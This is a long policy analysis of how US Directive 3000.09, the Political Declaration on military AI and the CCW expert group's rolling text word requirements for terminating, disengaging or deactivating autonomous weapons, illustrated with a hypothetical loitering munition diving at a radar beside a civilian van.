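# Requirements to Terminate an Engagement in Autonomous Weapons Policy and Proposed International Rules

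## What it means to terminate an engagement

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Since 2012 the US Department of Defense, the states behind a political declaration on military AI, and an expert group that meets in Geneva have produced provisions about stopping such weapons. Some of these provisions concern an attack already in progress, and others concern switching the weapon off. They variously use the terms "terminate," "disengage," "deactivate," and "self-destruct." Knowing what stopping would involve helps in judging whether a weapon meets such a provision.

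In a hypothetical case, an artillery crew wants to destroy an air-defense radar somewhere behind a ridge. It launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor detects a target and then dives into it. The crew enters the type of radar, draws a box on the map, sets a limit of ninety minutes and leaves the munition's software to select the particular radar. After half an hour, the sensor detects matching emissions, and the munition turns toward them and begins its dive. Then a delivery van pulls off the road and stops beside the radar.

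Everything is working properly, and the radar is a lawful target of the kind the crew wanted to hit, but the attack would now do more harm to civilians. Under the law of armed conflict, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that have joined it to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule doesn't specify how to call off a munition in mid-dive.

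### Four things under one name

In self-termination, the munition ends the engagement without any human action because it reaches a limit or condition that people set beforehand. In the example, it could stop when its time runs out, when it reaches the edge of its box, or perhaps when it loses the radar's signal because the enemy has switched the radar off. The van triggers none of these conditions. The munition is inside its box with an hour left, and its radar-emission sensor can't detect a parked vehicle. The developer could add a camera and image-recognition software, with a rule that the munition pulls up if a civilian vehicle appears within a set distance of the aim point. This would work only if someone had thought of vans in advance and the software recognized this one.

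Alternatively, a crew member watching the munition's video notices the van and sends an abort command. This is operator intervention, in which a person stops an engagement that the weapon has begun. It works much better for unexpected events because the person needs no prior rule about vans. However, the van must be visible in the video, the radio link must work in both directions, and there must be enough time for the command to arrive and the munition to turn away. Past some point in the dive, the munition can no longer turn away in time.

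Deactivation means switching off a system or one of its functions, whether or not an engagement is under way. A crew that flips a safety switch on the launch rail has deactivated the munition, and so has a crew that disables its target selection in flight. Neither step necessarily saves the van. Disabling target selection prevents the next engagement, but a munition that has already selected its radar may continue its dive. Cutting all power may not save the van either, because the warhead will still fall and could hit the van or something else that nobody was watching.

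Now suppose that the enemy is jamming radio frequencies around the radar, as an air-defense unit well might, and the abort command never arrives. What the weapon does next depends on its lost-link rule, which fixes what it must or must not do when its communications degrade or fail. The rule could require it to pull up and circle until the link returns, fly home, self-destruct over open ground, or finish the attack. Finishing the attack is a coherent rule, but it ends with the van destroyed, so having a clear lost-link rule doesn't guarantee that the weapon will stop its attack.

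There is a serious military argument for that choice. If the munition breaks off whenever the link drops, any enemy with a jammer can defeat it, and radars are the kind of target that jammers protect. An army that wants the weapon to work against radars will be reluctant to accept a rule that always favors breaking off.

A weapon can have one of these features without the others and still truthfully be advertised as one that "can be stopped". A homing missile with no radio receiver may have self-termination, destroying itself after a set flight time, but nobody can call it back, and a lost-link rule would be meaningless for it. A gun turret with a stop button and no limits of its own has operator intervention, but it will keep firing if the operator faints. A munition whose only safeguard is the switch on the launch rail can be deactivated only before launch. A munition with a good abort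 function and a rule to continue when the link fails is under human control only until the enemy jams its radio.

### Engagements and weapon categories

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a target, from the choice of the target to the effect on it. This definition is partly a matter of convention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines "target selection" and "unintended engagement" in its glossary, but not "engagement".

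The munition's half hour of circling is a search, and the engagement starts when the software selects the radar as its target. If the ninety minutes had run out during the search, the munition would have returned or self-destructed without terminating an engagement, because none had begun. A trial in which the munition stops searching when its time runs out is therefore no evidence that it would break off a dive.

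The directive's weapon categories depend mostly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its developers intend to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The crew that entered a type of radar and drew a box therefore launched an autonomous weapon. If it had picked one radar out of a drone photograph and entered that radar's position, the same aircraft would have counted as semi-autonomous, even though it would still have flown and homed unaided. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that maximize the likelihood that only the selected target is within the seeker's field when the seeker switches on.

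A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if no one can stop it after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, by definition, is designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon fails. (The 2012 version of the directive called these systems "human-supervised.") They are still autonomous because their software selects the targets.

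The Pentagon's label for a weapon affects whether top officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Many autonomous weapons need this approval, but semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither do operator-supervised autonomous weapons for certain defensive tasks, such as protecting a crewed ship from a salvo of missiles. The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities.

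### Two senses of "verify"

Engineers and diplomats use the word "verification" for different activities. In weapons engineering, it means checking that a system meets its written requirements. It is usually paired with validation, which checks that the system does its job in the conditions where people will use it. The 2023 directive uses "verification" in this engineering sense. Under it, US Department of Defense components verify and validate their weapons and run realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. For the loitering munition, that would roughly mean flying it at a mock radar, driving a vehicle up to the radar partway through the dive, sending the abort command and recording what happens, then repeating the test with a jammer running. The people who do this testing answer to the government that wants the weapon.

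In arms control, verification means that another state or an international body checks whether a government is keeping a commitment. Inspectors can count launchers or measure a missile, but a lost-link rule is much harder to check because it is software. The airframe looks the same whichever rule the developer has installed, and the owner can change the rule with an update after the inspectors leave.

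Governments also guard access to that software. In September 2026, just before the Geneva expert group adopted its final report, Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the session. Even if a munition broke off its dive in every one of a thousand trials, a neighboring state would have to rely on the owner's account of the results.

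### The documents

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that seeks to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) decides by consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out.

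Two of the five documents that matter most here come from that group. It drew up guiding principles in 2019. From 2024, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, organized the talks around a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible international instrument that he revised as negotiations went on. The version in the table is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with a status date of December 18.

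The remaining three come from the United States. Two are versions of Directive 3000.09, one from November 2012 and the 2023 text that replaced it under the same title. The third, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, launched in 2023, is a two-page list of measures for states that choose to endorse it.

| Document | Date | Author | Addressee | Legal force | Mentions termination? |
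|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, first version | November 21, 2012 | US Department of Defense | The Department's own organizations | Binding inside the Department until 2023 | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, second version | January 25, 2023 | US Department of Defense | The Department's own organizations | Binding inside the Department | Yes |
| Guiding principles | 2019 | CCW expert group | CCW member states | Not legally binding | No |
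| *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* | 2023 | United States, with endorsing states | Endorsing states | Political commitment, not legally binding | Yes |
| Rolling text | December 18, 2025 | Chair of the GGE on LAWS | States | None (a draft) | Yes |

"Binding" in the first two rows means binding on people who work for the Pentagon. Another government has no claim under the directive if an American weapon does not meet its requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the requirement that top officials approve a weapon in cases of urgent military need. A later Deputy Secretary can replace the directive, as Kathleen Hicks did in 2023.

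The rolling text has been revised since December 2025. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a version dated June 5, 2026, followed by the expert group's final report, which the group adopted by consensus on September 4. The following week, In den Bosch told states at a preparatory meeting that the elements from the rolling text had become the substance of that report, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report is not binding either. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November the convention's member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

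The expert group's rolling text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so the crew's munition plainly qualifies. The United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the final report was adopted, the chair recorded an understanding that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

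The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on intended use. A munition that can pick out a radar, but that an army uses only against radars its crews have already chosen, could then be semi-autonomous under the American definition and a lethal autonomous weapon system under the Geneva one. A rule about stopping "autonomous" weapons may therefore cover different weapons depending on who wrote it.

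### Five questions for any provision

How much a provision on termination pins down becomes clearer with five questions, which the case of the van makes concrete.

1. Who must act? It could be the munition's software, the crew or the commander who ordered the strike. In a text for governments it may be a state, which must see to it that somebody or some mechanism can act.
2. What triggers the termination? A clock, a boundary on a map, a dead radio link and a civilian van are all possible triggers, and a weapon may respond to every one of them except the van.
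3. How fast must it happen? An abort that takes effect after impact is worthless, so a figure in seconds means little until one knows how much of the dive is left.
4. How reliably? One successful abort on a clear day shows that the function exists. How often it works with a jammer running and a tired crew is another matter.
5. Who checks? It may be the developer, a separate test office in the same ministry, another state, or nobody.

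A careful reader can tell from a provision's wording who terminates an engagement and what triggers the termination. Speed and reliability need numbers, which may appear in the provision, in the specifications of a particular weapon, or nowhere. A provision without numbers can still be meaningful, because developers can set a sensible figure for each weapon. A single figure would probably be wrong for most weapons, which range from a ship's gun that must fire within seconds to a munition that circles for an hour. But outsiders seldom see a weapon's specifications, so how useful the figures are to them depends on who has checked that the weapon meets them.

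## The wording of the US directive in 2012 and 2023

The termination clause of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the American rule that applies most directly to the diving munition. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within set limits to end the engagement or get input from its operator. The clause dates from November 2012. A 2017 amendment updated the directive's organizational titles and references but did not change the clause. Its wording changed in January 2023, when a new directive replaced the old one.

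The clause is one item in a list. The list's introduction specifies how confident testing, training and doctrine should make the department that its weapons will behave as the list requires. Both versions cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so the clause also applies to a fire-and-forget missile.

| Part of the clause | 2012, paragraph 4.a.(1)(b) | 2023, paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) |
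|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | Testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" the result | The same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" in it |
| Limits on the engagement | "in a timeframe" | "within a timeframe and geographic area", with "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" |
| Source of the limits | "consistent with commander and operator intentions" | Same words |
| Trigger | "if unable to do so" | Same words |
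| One permitted response | "terminate engagements" | "terminate the engagement" |
| The other permitted response | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" |
| Condition on the input | "before continuing the engagement" | Same words |

The omission of "human" in the 2023 column doesn't change the meaning, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The other changes do, though not all in the same direction.

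### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) reviewed the new text line by line and called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also found the phrase weaker, and noted that it appears six times in the 2023 directive and never in the 2012 one.

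According to the review, the new sentence also suggests that once the department has run its tests, its weapons will count as sufficiently robust. This worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to the 2012 text, in which the same measures "will ensure" the result.

The softer wording is also defensible. No test program can ensure that a munition will always break off when it should, because it may meet a situation that nobody tested. "Sufficient confidence" is closer to what testers can deliver, provided that somebody decides how much is sufficient. The directive gives no figure, though it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects this work to help settle how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon has to be, but the thresholds themselves would be in another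 document.

The 2023 directive still uses the word "ensure" in its section on testing, which is meant to ensure that weapons function as anticipated and are robust enough to minimize failures. The termination clause came between these two items in the original list, but the 2023 section on testing does not repeat it.

In 2012 the clause was a single sentence governed by "ensure". The US Department of Defense split it into two sentences in the 2023 version. Under the second, systems unable to finish within the limits "will terminate the engagement" or obtain input. Someone who wanted a strict rule could argue that this sentence stands alone, not qualified by the lead-in's reference to confidence. The layout weakens that argument because the sentence is still part of a list item under the lead-in, but a lawyer could argue either reading.

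### From "seek" to "obtain"

Suppose the crew's munition has selected the radar, but its ninety minutes will soon run out, before it can reach the target. Its software sends the crew a request for more time but gets no answer because the enemy is jamming.

Under the 2012 wording, a munition that requests input and receives no reply has still sought input. The clause does not require anyone to reply, so on a literal reading the munition could continue the attack. Most people would probably say that asking before continuing implies waiting for the answer, but a developer who wanted a weapon that works under jamming would have had a reason to prefer the literal reading. The 2023 wording requires the munition to obtain input before continuing, so if it receives no reply, it must terminate the engagement.

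Of the changes, this one most helps those who want weapons to stop. Neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch comments on it, though Scharre said he would flag only the most significant changes. The change is weakened because the directive does not define "input". If a crew member with no video feed types "continue", the munition has obtained operator input, and the engagement may go on without anyone knowing more about it than before.

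### More limits, and what they bound

The 2012 clause had only a time limit. The 2023 clause adds a geographic area and leaves room for other constraints. Human Rights Watch lists these changes among the improvements. Scharre concludes from the 2023 clause that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography".

It isn't clear that the wording supports Scharre's conclusion. The clause limits *engagements*, and a search is not an engagement until the software selects a target. A munition with solar panels might patrol half a country for a month, while each of its attacks takes forty seconds and covers three kilometers from target selection to impact. It would complete every engagement within a short time and a small area, but its search would have almost no limits. Scharre's conclusion follows if "engagement" starts at launch, or if the commander's intended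 limits also cover the search. The directive does not define the word, so he may be right about what the drafters meant, but a developer could read the clause as excluding the search.

The phrase about other constraints may matter more than the one about geography. It could include weather, altitude or, most usefully, the presence of civilians. If the crew intends the attack to go ahead only when no civilian vehicle is within fifty meters, and the munition has a camera that can check this, then the van beside the radar prevents it from completing the engagement within its constraints, and it must break off the attack or request operator input. The 2012 clause could not have applied to the van. But the 2023 text does not require anyone to set such a constraint, and it does not specify who decides which constraints are "relevant".

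### How the clause works

If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits, the clause requires it to terminate the engagement or obtain input. The clause requires nothing when the weapon can complete the engagement within its limits, however badly the engagement is going in other respects.

The directive bases the limits on what the commander and operator intend, which is sensible because they know what the operation requires. But the munition acts only on its settings, which may not match their intentions. For example, a commander may want a radar destroyed before friendly troops cross a ridge at noon. If the crew launches at 11:00 and enters the usual 90-minute limit, the munition could still select the radar and dive at 12:10. Under the directive's wording, the engagement would have run ten minutes past its limit, but the munition could not detect this because its programmed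 time would not have expired.

A commander's intentions can also be very broad. One who honestly intends a week-long hunt over an entire province has set limits that satisfy the clause, but a weapon will rarely reach them.

In practice, the developer decides in advance whether a weapon will terminate or get input, by choosing what hardware to install. A homing missile with no radio receiver can comply only by terminating. A munition with a good link can be built to request input every time, and then the outcome depends on the crew. Both designs satisfy the clause, so a weapon can comply without ever being able to break off an attack on its own.

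### The wrong target, on time and in the right place

A crew might give a munition ninety minutes to search a mapped area for a type of air-defense radar. The area also contains a civilian weather radar with a similar signal. At minute forty, the munition's software mistakes the weather radar for the target, and the munition dives and hits it squarely half a minute later.

Nothing in this sequence triggers the termination clause. The munition finished fifty minutes before its time limit and stayed inside its assigned area, and its software could detect no failure in the engagement.

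Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. Reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. According to the article, the definition of a "specific target group" leaves open whether the drones should then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, so long as they stay in the original search area, since the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. The termination clause has the same gap. If the swarm is on schedule and in the right place, a drone that destroys a tank from another unit, or a tracked ambulance, has still completed an engagement within a timeframe and a geographic area.

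"Only tanks from this formation" can be read as an operational constraint under the 2023 wording, so a drone that can't find such tanks must stop or ask its operator. I think this is the best reading of the clause for safety, but the trigger depends on the drone's own assessment of the scene. If the drone misidentifies an ambulance as one of those tanks, it will also assess the attack as within its constraints and continue.

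The directive does address wrong targets elsewhere, mostly through steps taken before launch. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". A provision added in 2023 requires senior officials to verify, before formal development, that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre calls this an important addition. It should lead to better target recognition and more careful use, but it does not require the munition to break off an attack.

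The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. The 2012 directive defined it as force *resulting in damage to* people or objects that operators did not intend as targets, and the 2023 directive defined it as force *against* people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Human Rights Watch thinks this narrows the term, so that the policy would cover an attack aimed at a civilian but not an attack that damages civilian infrastructure and harms civilians as a result. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the department had wanted to broaden the term to include anything the weapon targeted that it should not have.

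The review's quotations leave out the end of the definition, which in both versions includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". A strike on the radar that wrecked the van and did excessive harm to civilians would therefore count as unintended under either version. The new wording may no longer cover lesser damage to things nearby. That is a smaller loss than the review implies, though the official's account does not fully explain it.

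### Switching off functions

Apart from the termination clause, both versions use the same wording to require an interface with clear procedures for trained operators "to activate and deactivate system functions".

The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating system functions, but a checklist for a switch on the launch rail could satisfy that requirement. A crew that can disable one function, such as a munition's target search, may still be unable to halt its dive. The directive does not require the procedures to work in flight, over a jammed link or within any particular time. The 2023 text improves the surrounding provisions. The interface should now indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, which would help a crew member who has seconds to work out whether the munition is waiting for operator input.

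The 2023 directive also reprints the Defense Department's 2020 AI ethics principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

### Operators who can intervene

The directive's most useful wording on a person's ability to stop an attack under way is in the glossary's definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Operators must be able to step in, even when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition has not changed since 2012, except for the term's name.

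The definition is stricter than the termination clause in one respect, because the operator can stop an engagement for any reason without waiting for the weapon to exceed a limit. It also sets a kind of deadline, since the operator must be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. That makes sense for a category that includes fast defensive guns, because a gun that fires at the wrong aircraft may do unacceptable damage with its first burst, while a slower system may leave the operator a minute to intervene. But the directive has no test for "unacceptable", and reasonable officers could disagree about whether one wrecked van counts as unacceptable damage.

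The wording is also only a definition. A weapon whose operators can't stop it in time falls into a different category and will in most cases need senior review, but failing to meet the definition does not itself break any rule.

The glossary lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of weapon failure. This list and the phrase about weapon failure together imply that operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when the link to it is bad. That requirement is awkward, though it is easy enough to meet for a gun on a ship with its crew aboard, because someone can walk over and cut the power.

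The 2012 directive exempted defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected crewed installations or were mounted on crewed platforms. The 2023 text added "networked defense", in which the weapon need not be in the same place as the people it protects. Scharre explains that the old wording had kept people close enough to the weapon to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so such a weapon may have nobody near it.

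Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* concludes that if the network goes down and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. It adds that this could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but lead to deaths if the system fires in error. The directive does not settle whether such a weapon is exempt. The exemption does not require the weapon to hold fire when the link drops, but it covers only supervised weapons, and a weapon that nobody can stop during a network failure does not obviously meet that definition. A developer could resolve the conflict by adding an automatic cease-fire for lost links or by keeping someone nearby with a switch, though the directive requires neither.

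### The lost-link rule that disappeared

The 2012 US Department of Defense directive had an explicit rule for lost communications. Paragraph 4.c.(1) covered semi-autonomous weapons on, or integrated with, unmanned platforms such as armed drones. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", the system was not to select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule.

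The 2012 rule kept a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when it lost contact with its operators, but did not require it to break off an attack already begun. If a drone crew selected a truck and the link failed before the drone fired, the rule let the drone destroy that truck but barred it from choosing a second one by itself.

Two recent cases illustrate how the old rule would have applied, although the directive does not bind other countries. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 selected target groups at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust their flight paths, pick out targets and detonate without a radio signal. The old rule broadly allowed this, since people had chosen the groups. A 2021 UN report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating forces with no data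 link to an operator. The rule was meant to prevent such attacks if operators had not chosen the targets first. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon acted autonomously.

The omission changed the approval process less than it seems. Even in 2012, a weapon that fell outside the rule could go to top officials for approval, so the rule worked as a condition for skipping senior review. In 2023, a semi-autonomous weapon skips that review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone programmed to pick its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs approval. Perhaps the drafters thought the old sentence redundant, but the 2023 text gives no reason for the omission, and Scharre's annotations don't mention it.

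The 2023 directive dropped the 2012 requirement that the system be designed not to behave this way. Its condition depends instead on what people intend. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. People apply doctrine, so if jamming cuts them off from the weapon, only its software can restrain it, and the directive no longer includes an explicit sentence about what the software must not do. Testers should still catch the problem, since communications degradation counts as a cause of failure, but they no longer have a specific rule to test against.

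Neither version has a general requirement that a weapon break off an attack because it has lost its communications link. A munition that can still complete the attack within its time and area limits may do so without the link.

### Minimizing failure without holding fire

The 2023 glossary adds that minimizing failure means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. A weapon that avoids all risk because it never attacks anything is not what the directive asks for.

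Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, which it wants states to prohibit. The disagreement is about whether such weapons should exist. Once the department has decided to build a weapon, the passage is hard to dispute, because a munition that never fires is safe but useless.

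The gloss affects termination only indirectly. It explains the phrase about minimizing failure, which comes right after the termination clause, so it does not loosen the clause itself. But it does bear on how readily a weapon should abort an attack. For example, a camera might look for civilian vehicles near the aim point. At a sensitive setting, it might abort 95 of every 100 attacks in which a van is present, but also 30 of every 100 in which none is, because shadows and wreckage cause false detections. At a less sensitive setting, those numbers might be 70 and 5. A program manager could cite the gloss to justify the less sensitive setting. The gloss doesn't specify which rate is acceptable, and that term is as open here as "unacceptable" is in the definition of a supervised weapon.

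### How big a change was it?

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new directive to reporters in January 2023, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He said the department released it because it had to reissue, update or cancel the directive after ten years. He also said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reported that Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure amounted to a green light for program managers, and that Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

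Horowitz's description fits the review process, which most of his critics were also discussing, better than it fits the wording on termination. The 2023 wording added limits that a weapon must respect and no longer allowed it to ask for operator input and continue without an answer. The department also promised less certainty that these measures would work, and dropped the one sentence about lost communications links. A weapon that met the 2012 wording could fail the 2023 wording, for instance if it limited the duration of an engagement but not its area.

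Human Rights Watch also criticizes the removal of "control" from the text. In 2012, the item after the termination clause ended with failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version omits that ending. The Pentagon official said that the department removed the word for technical accuracy, and because it had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The critics have a point about diplomacy, since the United States has repeatedly objected to the word in international talks. However, the deleted phrase was about hijacking, so its removal does not reduce an operator's ability to stop an attack, and other paragraphs of the new text still cover unauthorized parties who interfere with a weapon.

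### The five questions

| Question | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The weapon, by terminating or asking; for supervised weapons, operators must also be able to step in | The same, except that an operator has to answer before the weapon continues |
| What triggers it? | Inability to finish in the intended time | Inability to finish in the intended time and area, or within another relevant constraint |
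| How fast? | No figure; for supervised weapons, before unacceptable damage | No change |
| How reliably? | "Ensure", with no rate | "Sufficient confidence", with no rate |
| Who checks? | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |

The directive's phrase "before continuing the engagement" requires operator input to come before the attack, which assumes that the engagement can pause. A circling munition can wait for its crew, but a munition in its final dive can't, and below a certain height it can't turn away either. Whether the clause has any effect during the dive depends on when the weapon checks its limits. If it checks when it selects the target and calculates that the dive will end in time, it has done all it usefully can. If it checks only when the time limit expires, that may happen partway through the dive, when the weapon can no longer comply. The directive doesn't specify when a weapon should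 check.

For weapons that need senior review, both versions of the directive require top officials to confirm, before formal development, that the design meets the termination requirement. Neither version gives anyone outside the US government a role in checking this.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 wording may change. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews of the directive to keep up with AI capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The 90 days ended on September 3.

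The White House's aims for the new text are only partly clear. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the instruction as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and lists a classified annex due on the same timetable. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises that fielded systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable". Neither phrase guarantees that the termination clause will survive in its present form. A munition that completes an attack its commander ordered also respects the chain of command, and "controllable" might mean, but need not mean, that people can stop a weapon mid-attack.

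A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to provoke such incidents. He wrote that procedures under the 2023 directive ensure that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". Both phrases are looser than the directive's text. The geographic limit applies to engagements and may not cover the search before them. "Allow for termination" suggests that somebody can always stop the weapon, but the directive comes close to requiring that only for supervised weapons. Other weapons must stop or get operator input only when they can't complete an engagement within their limits.

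Gallego asked six questions in his letter and requested answers by June 26. They concern friendly fire, adversaries who might exploit incidents, the briefing of allies and the protection of civilians in host countries, but none concerns whether the termination clause will stay. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published the week after the letter, he said he had not yet heard back. A Defense Department official told the same outlet that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version requires this, and under the directive's own definition an autonomous weapon needs nobody to step in between its activation and its attack on a target that it has chosen itself.

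Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried than the senator. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the 2023 text could adapt to new technology. But he saw a chance for Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law. The Senate's June version of the annual defense bill would have done some of this by turning parts of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into statute. Without a statute, an annual review could change the wording every year.

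In late July 2026, Just Security still described the update as pending. Searches on December 4, three months after the deadline, found no new public text but could not rule one out. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a DefenseScoop article about the new command published two days earlier, does not mention a revised directive, which is weak evidence either way. The department may have finished the update without publishing it, or it may be late. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 wording is the latest public version.

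## The Political Declaration's promise to disengage or deactivate

One of the AI ethics principles reprinted in the 2023 directive includes a looser sentence about stopping a system. The Defense Innovation Board, outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, wrote the first draft of that sentence in 2019. The United States later offered a version to other governments, and it is now measure J, the last of ten measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The board's draft made the ability to switch a system off a requirement, but the November 2023 text of the declaration gives it only as an example.

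| Text | Date | What it calls for | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, draft | 2019 | Ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Defense Innovation Board, final | October 31, 2019 | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Same words |
| Pentagon's "Governable" principle | February 24, 2020 | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |
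| Directive 3000.09, paragraph 1.2.f.(5) | January 25, 2023 | Same words as in 2020 | Same words as in 2020 |
| Declaration, first version | February 16, 2023 | Same words as in 2020 | Same words as in 2020 |
| Declaration, second version | November 2023 | "appropriate safeguards", with disengaging or deactivating as an example | Same words as in 2020 |

### The board's off switch

The Pentagon asked the board for ethical principles in 2018, according to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). About 4,000 Google employees had petitioned against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Some board members thought the draft principle on stopping AI systems left too much to chance, so the board inserted the words "human or automated".

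The insertion does not require that people be able to switch a system off, because the "or" makes an automatic cutoff enough. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* describes it as a compromise over that requirement. A footnote in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains why the board did not require that people be able to disable AI systems completely. The Pentagon already had weapons without AI that nobody could turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI might constrain its options.

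In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, board member Danny Hillis, a computer designer, calls for a reliable off switch that works automatically or by hand. Fellow member Milo Medin, then a Google vice president, describes separate hardware that stops the main software from taking certain forbidden actions. On the loitering munition, this could be a second processor that stores the corners of the crew's box and aborts the dive if the aim point is outside it. The processor would still work if the target-recognition software failed.

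But an automatic cutoff for "unintended behavior" tends to become a preset limit, like those in the termination clause. The second processor would not stop a dive at a civilian weather radar inside the box. A person watching might stop it, so it matters whether the text requires someone to watch.

A representative of the Arms Control Association, a nongovernmental group in Washington, had asked the board for a more specific requirement, that autonomous systems deactivate automatically if they lose contact with their operators. This lost-link rule would have been easy to test, but the board's principle does not mention communications.

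When the Pentagon adopted the principles, it dropped "human or automated" and shortened the trigger to "unintended behavior", as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* shows. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the final language kept the board's "spirit and intent".

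Deleting "escalatory" does little harm, since unintended escalation is still unintended behavior. After the other deletion, the sentence no longer specifies who disengages the systems. On a literal reading, the AI capabilities themselves must be able to disengage deployed systems. Shanahan's paraphrase, as PBS reported it, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" them. That is a more natural reading, but it also leaves open who does it.

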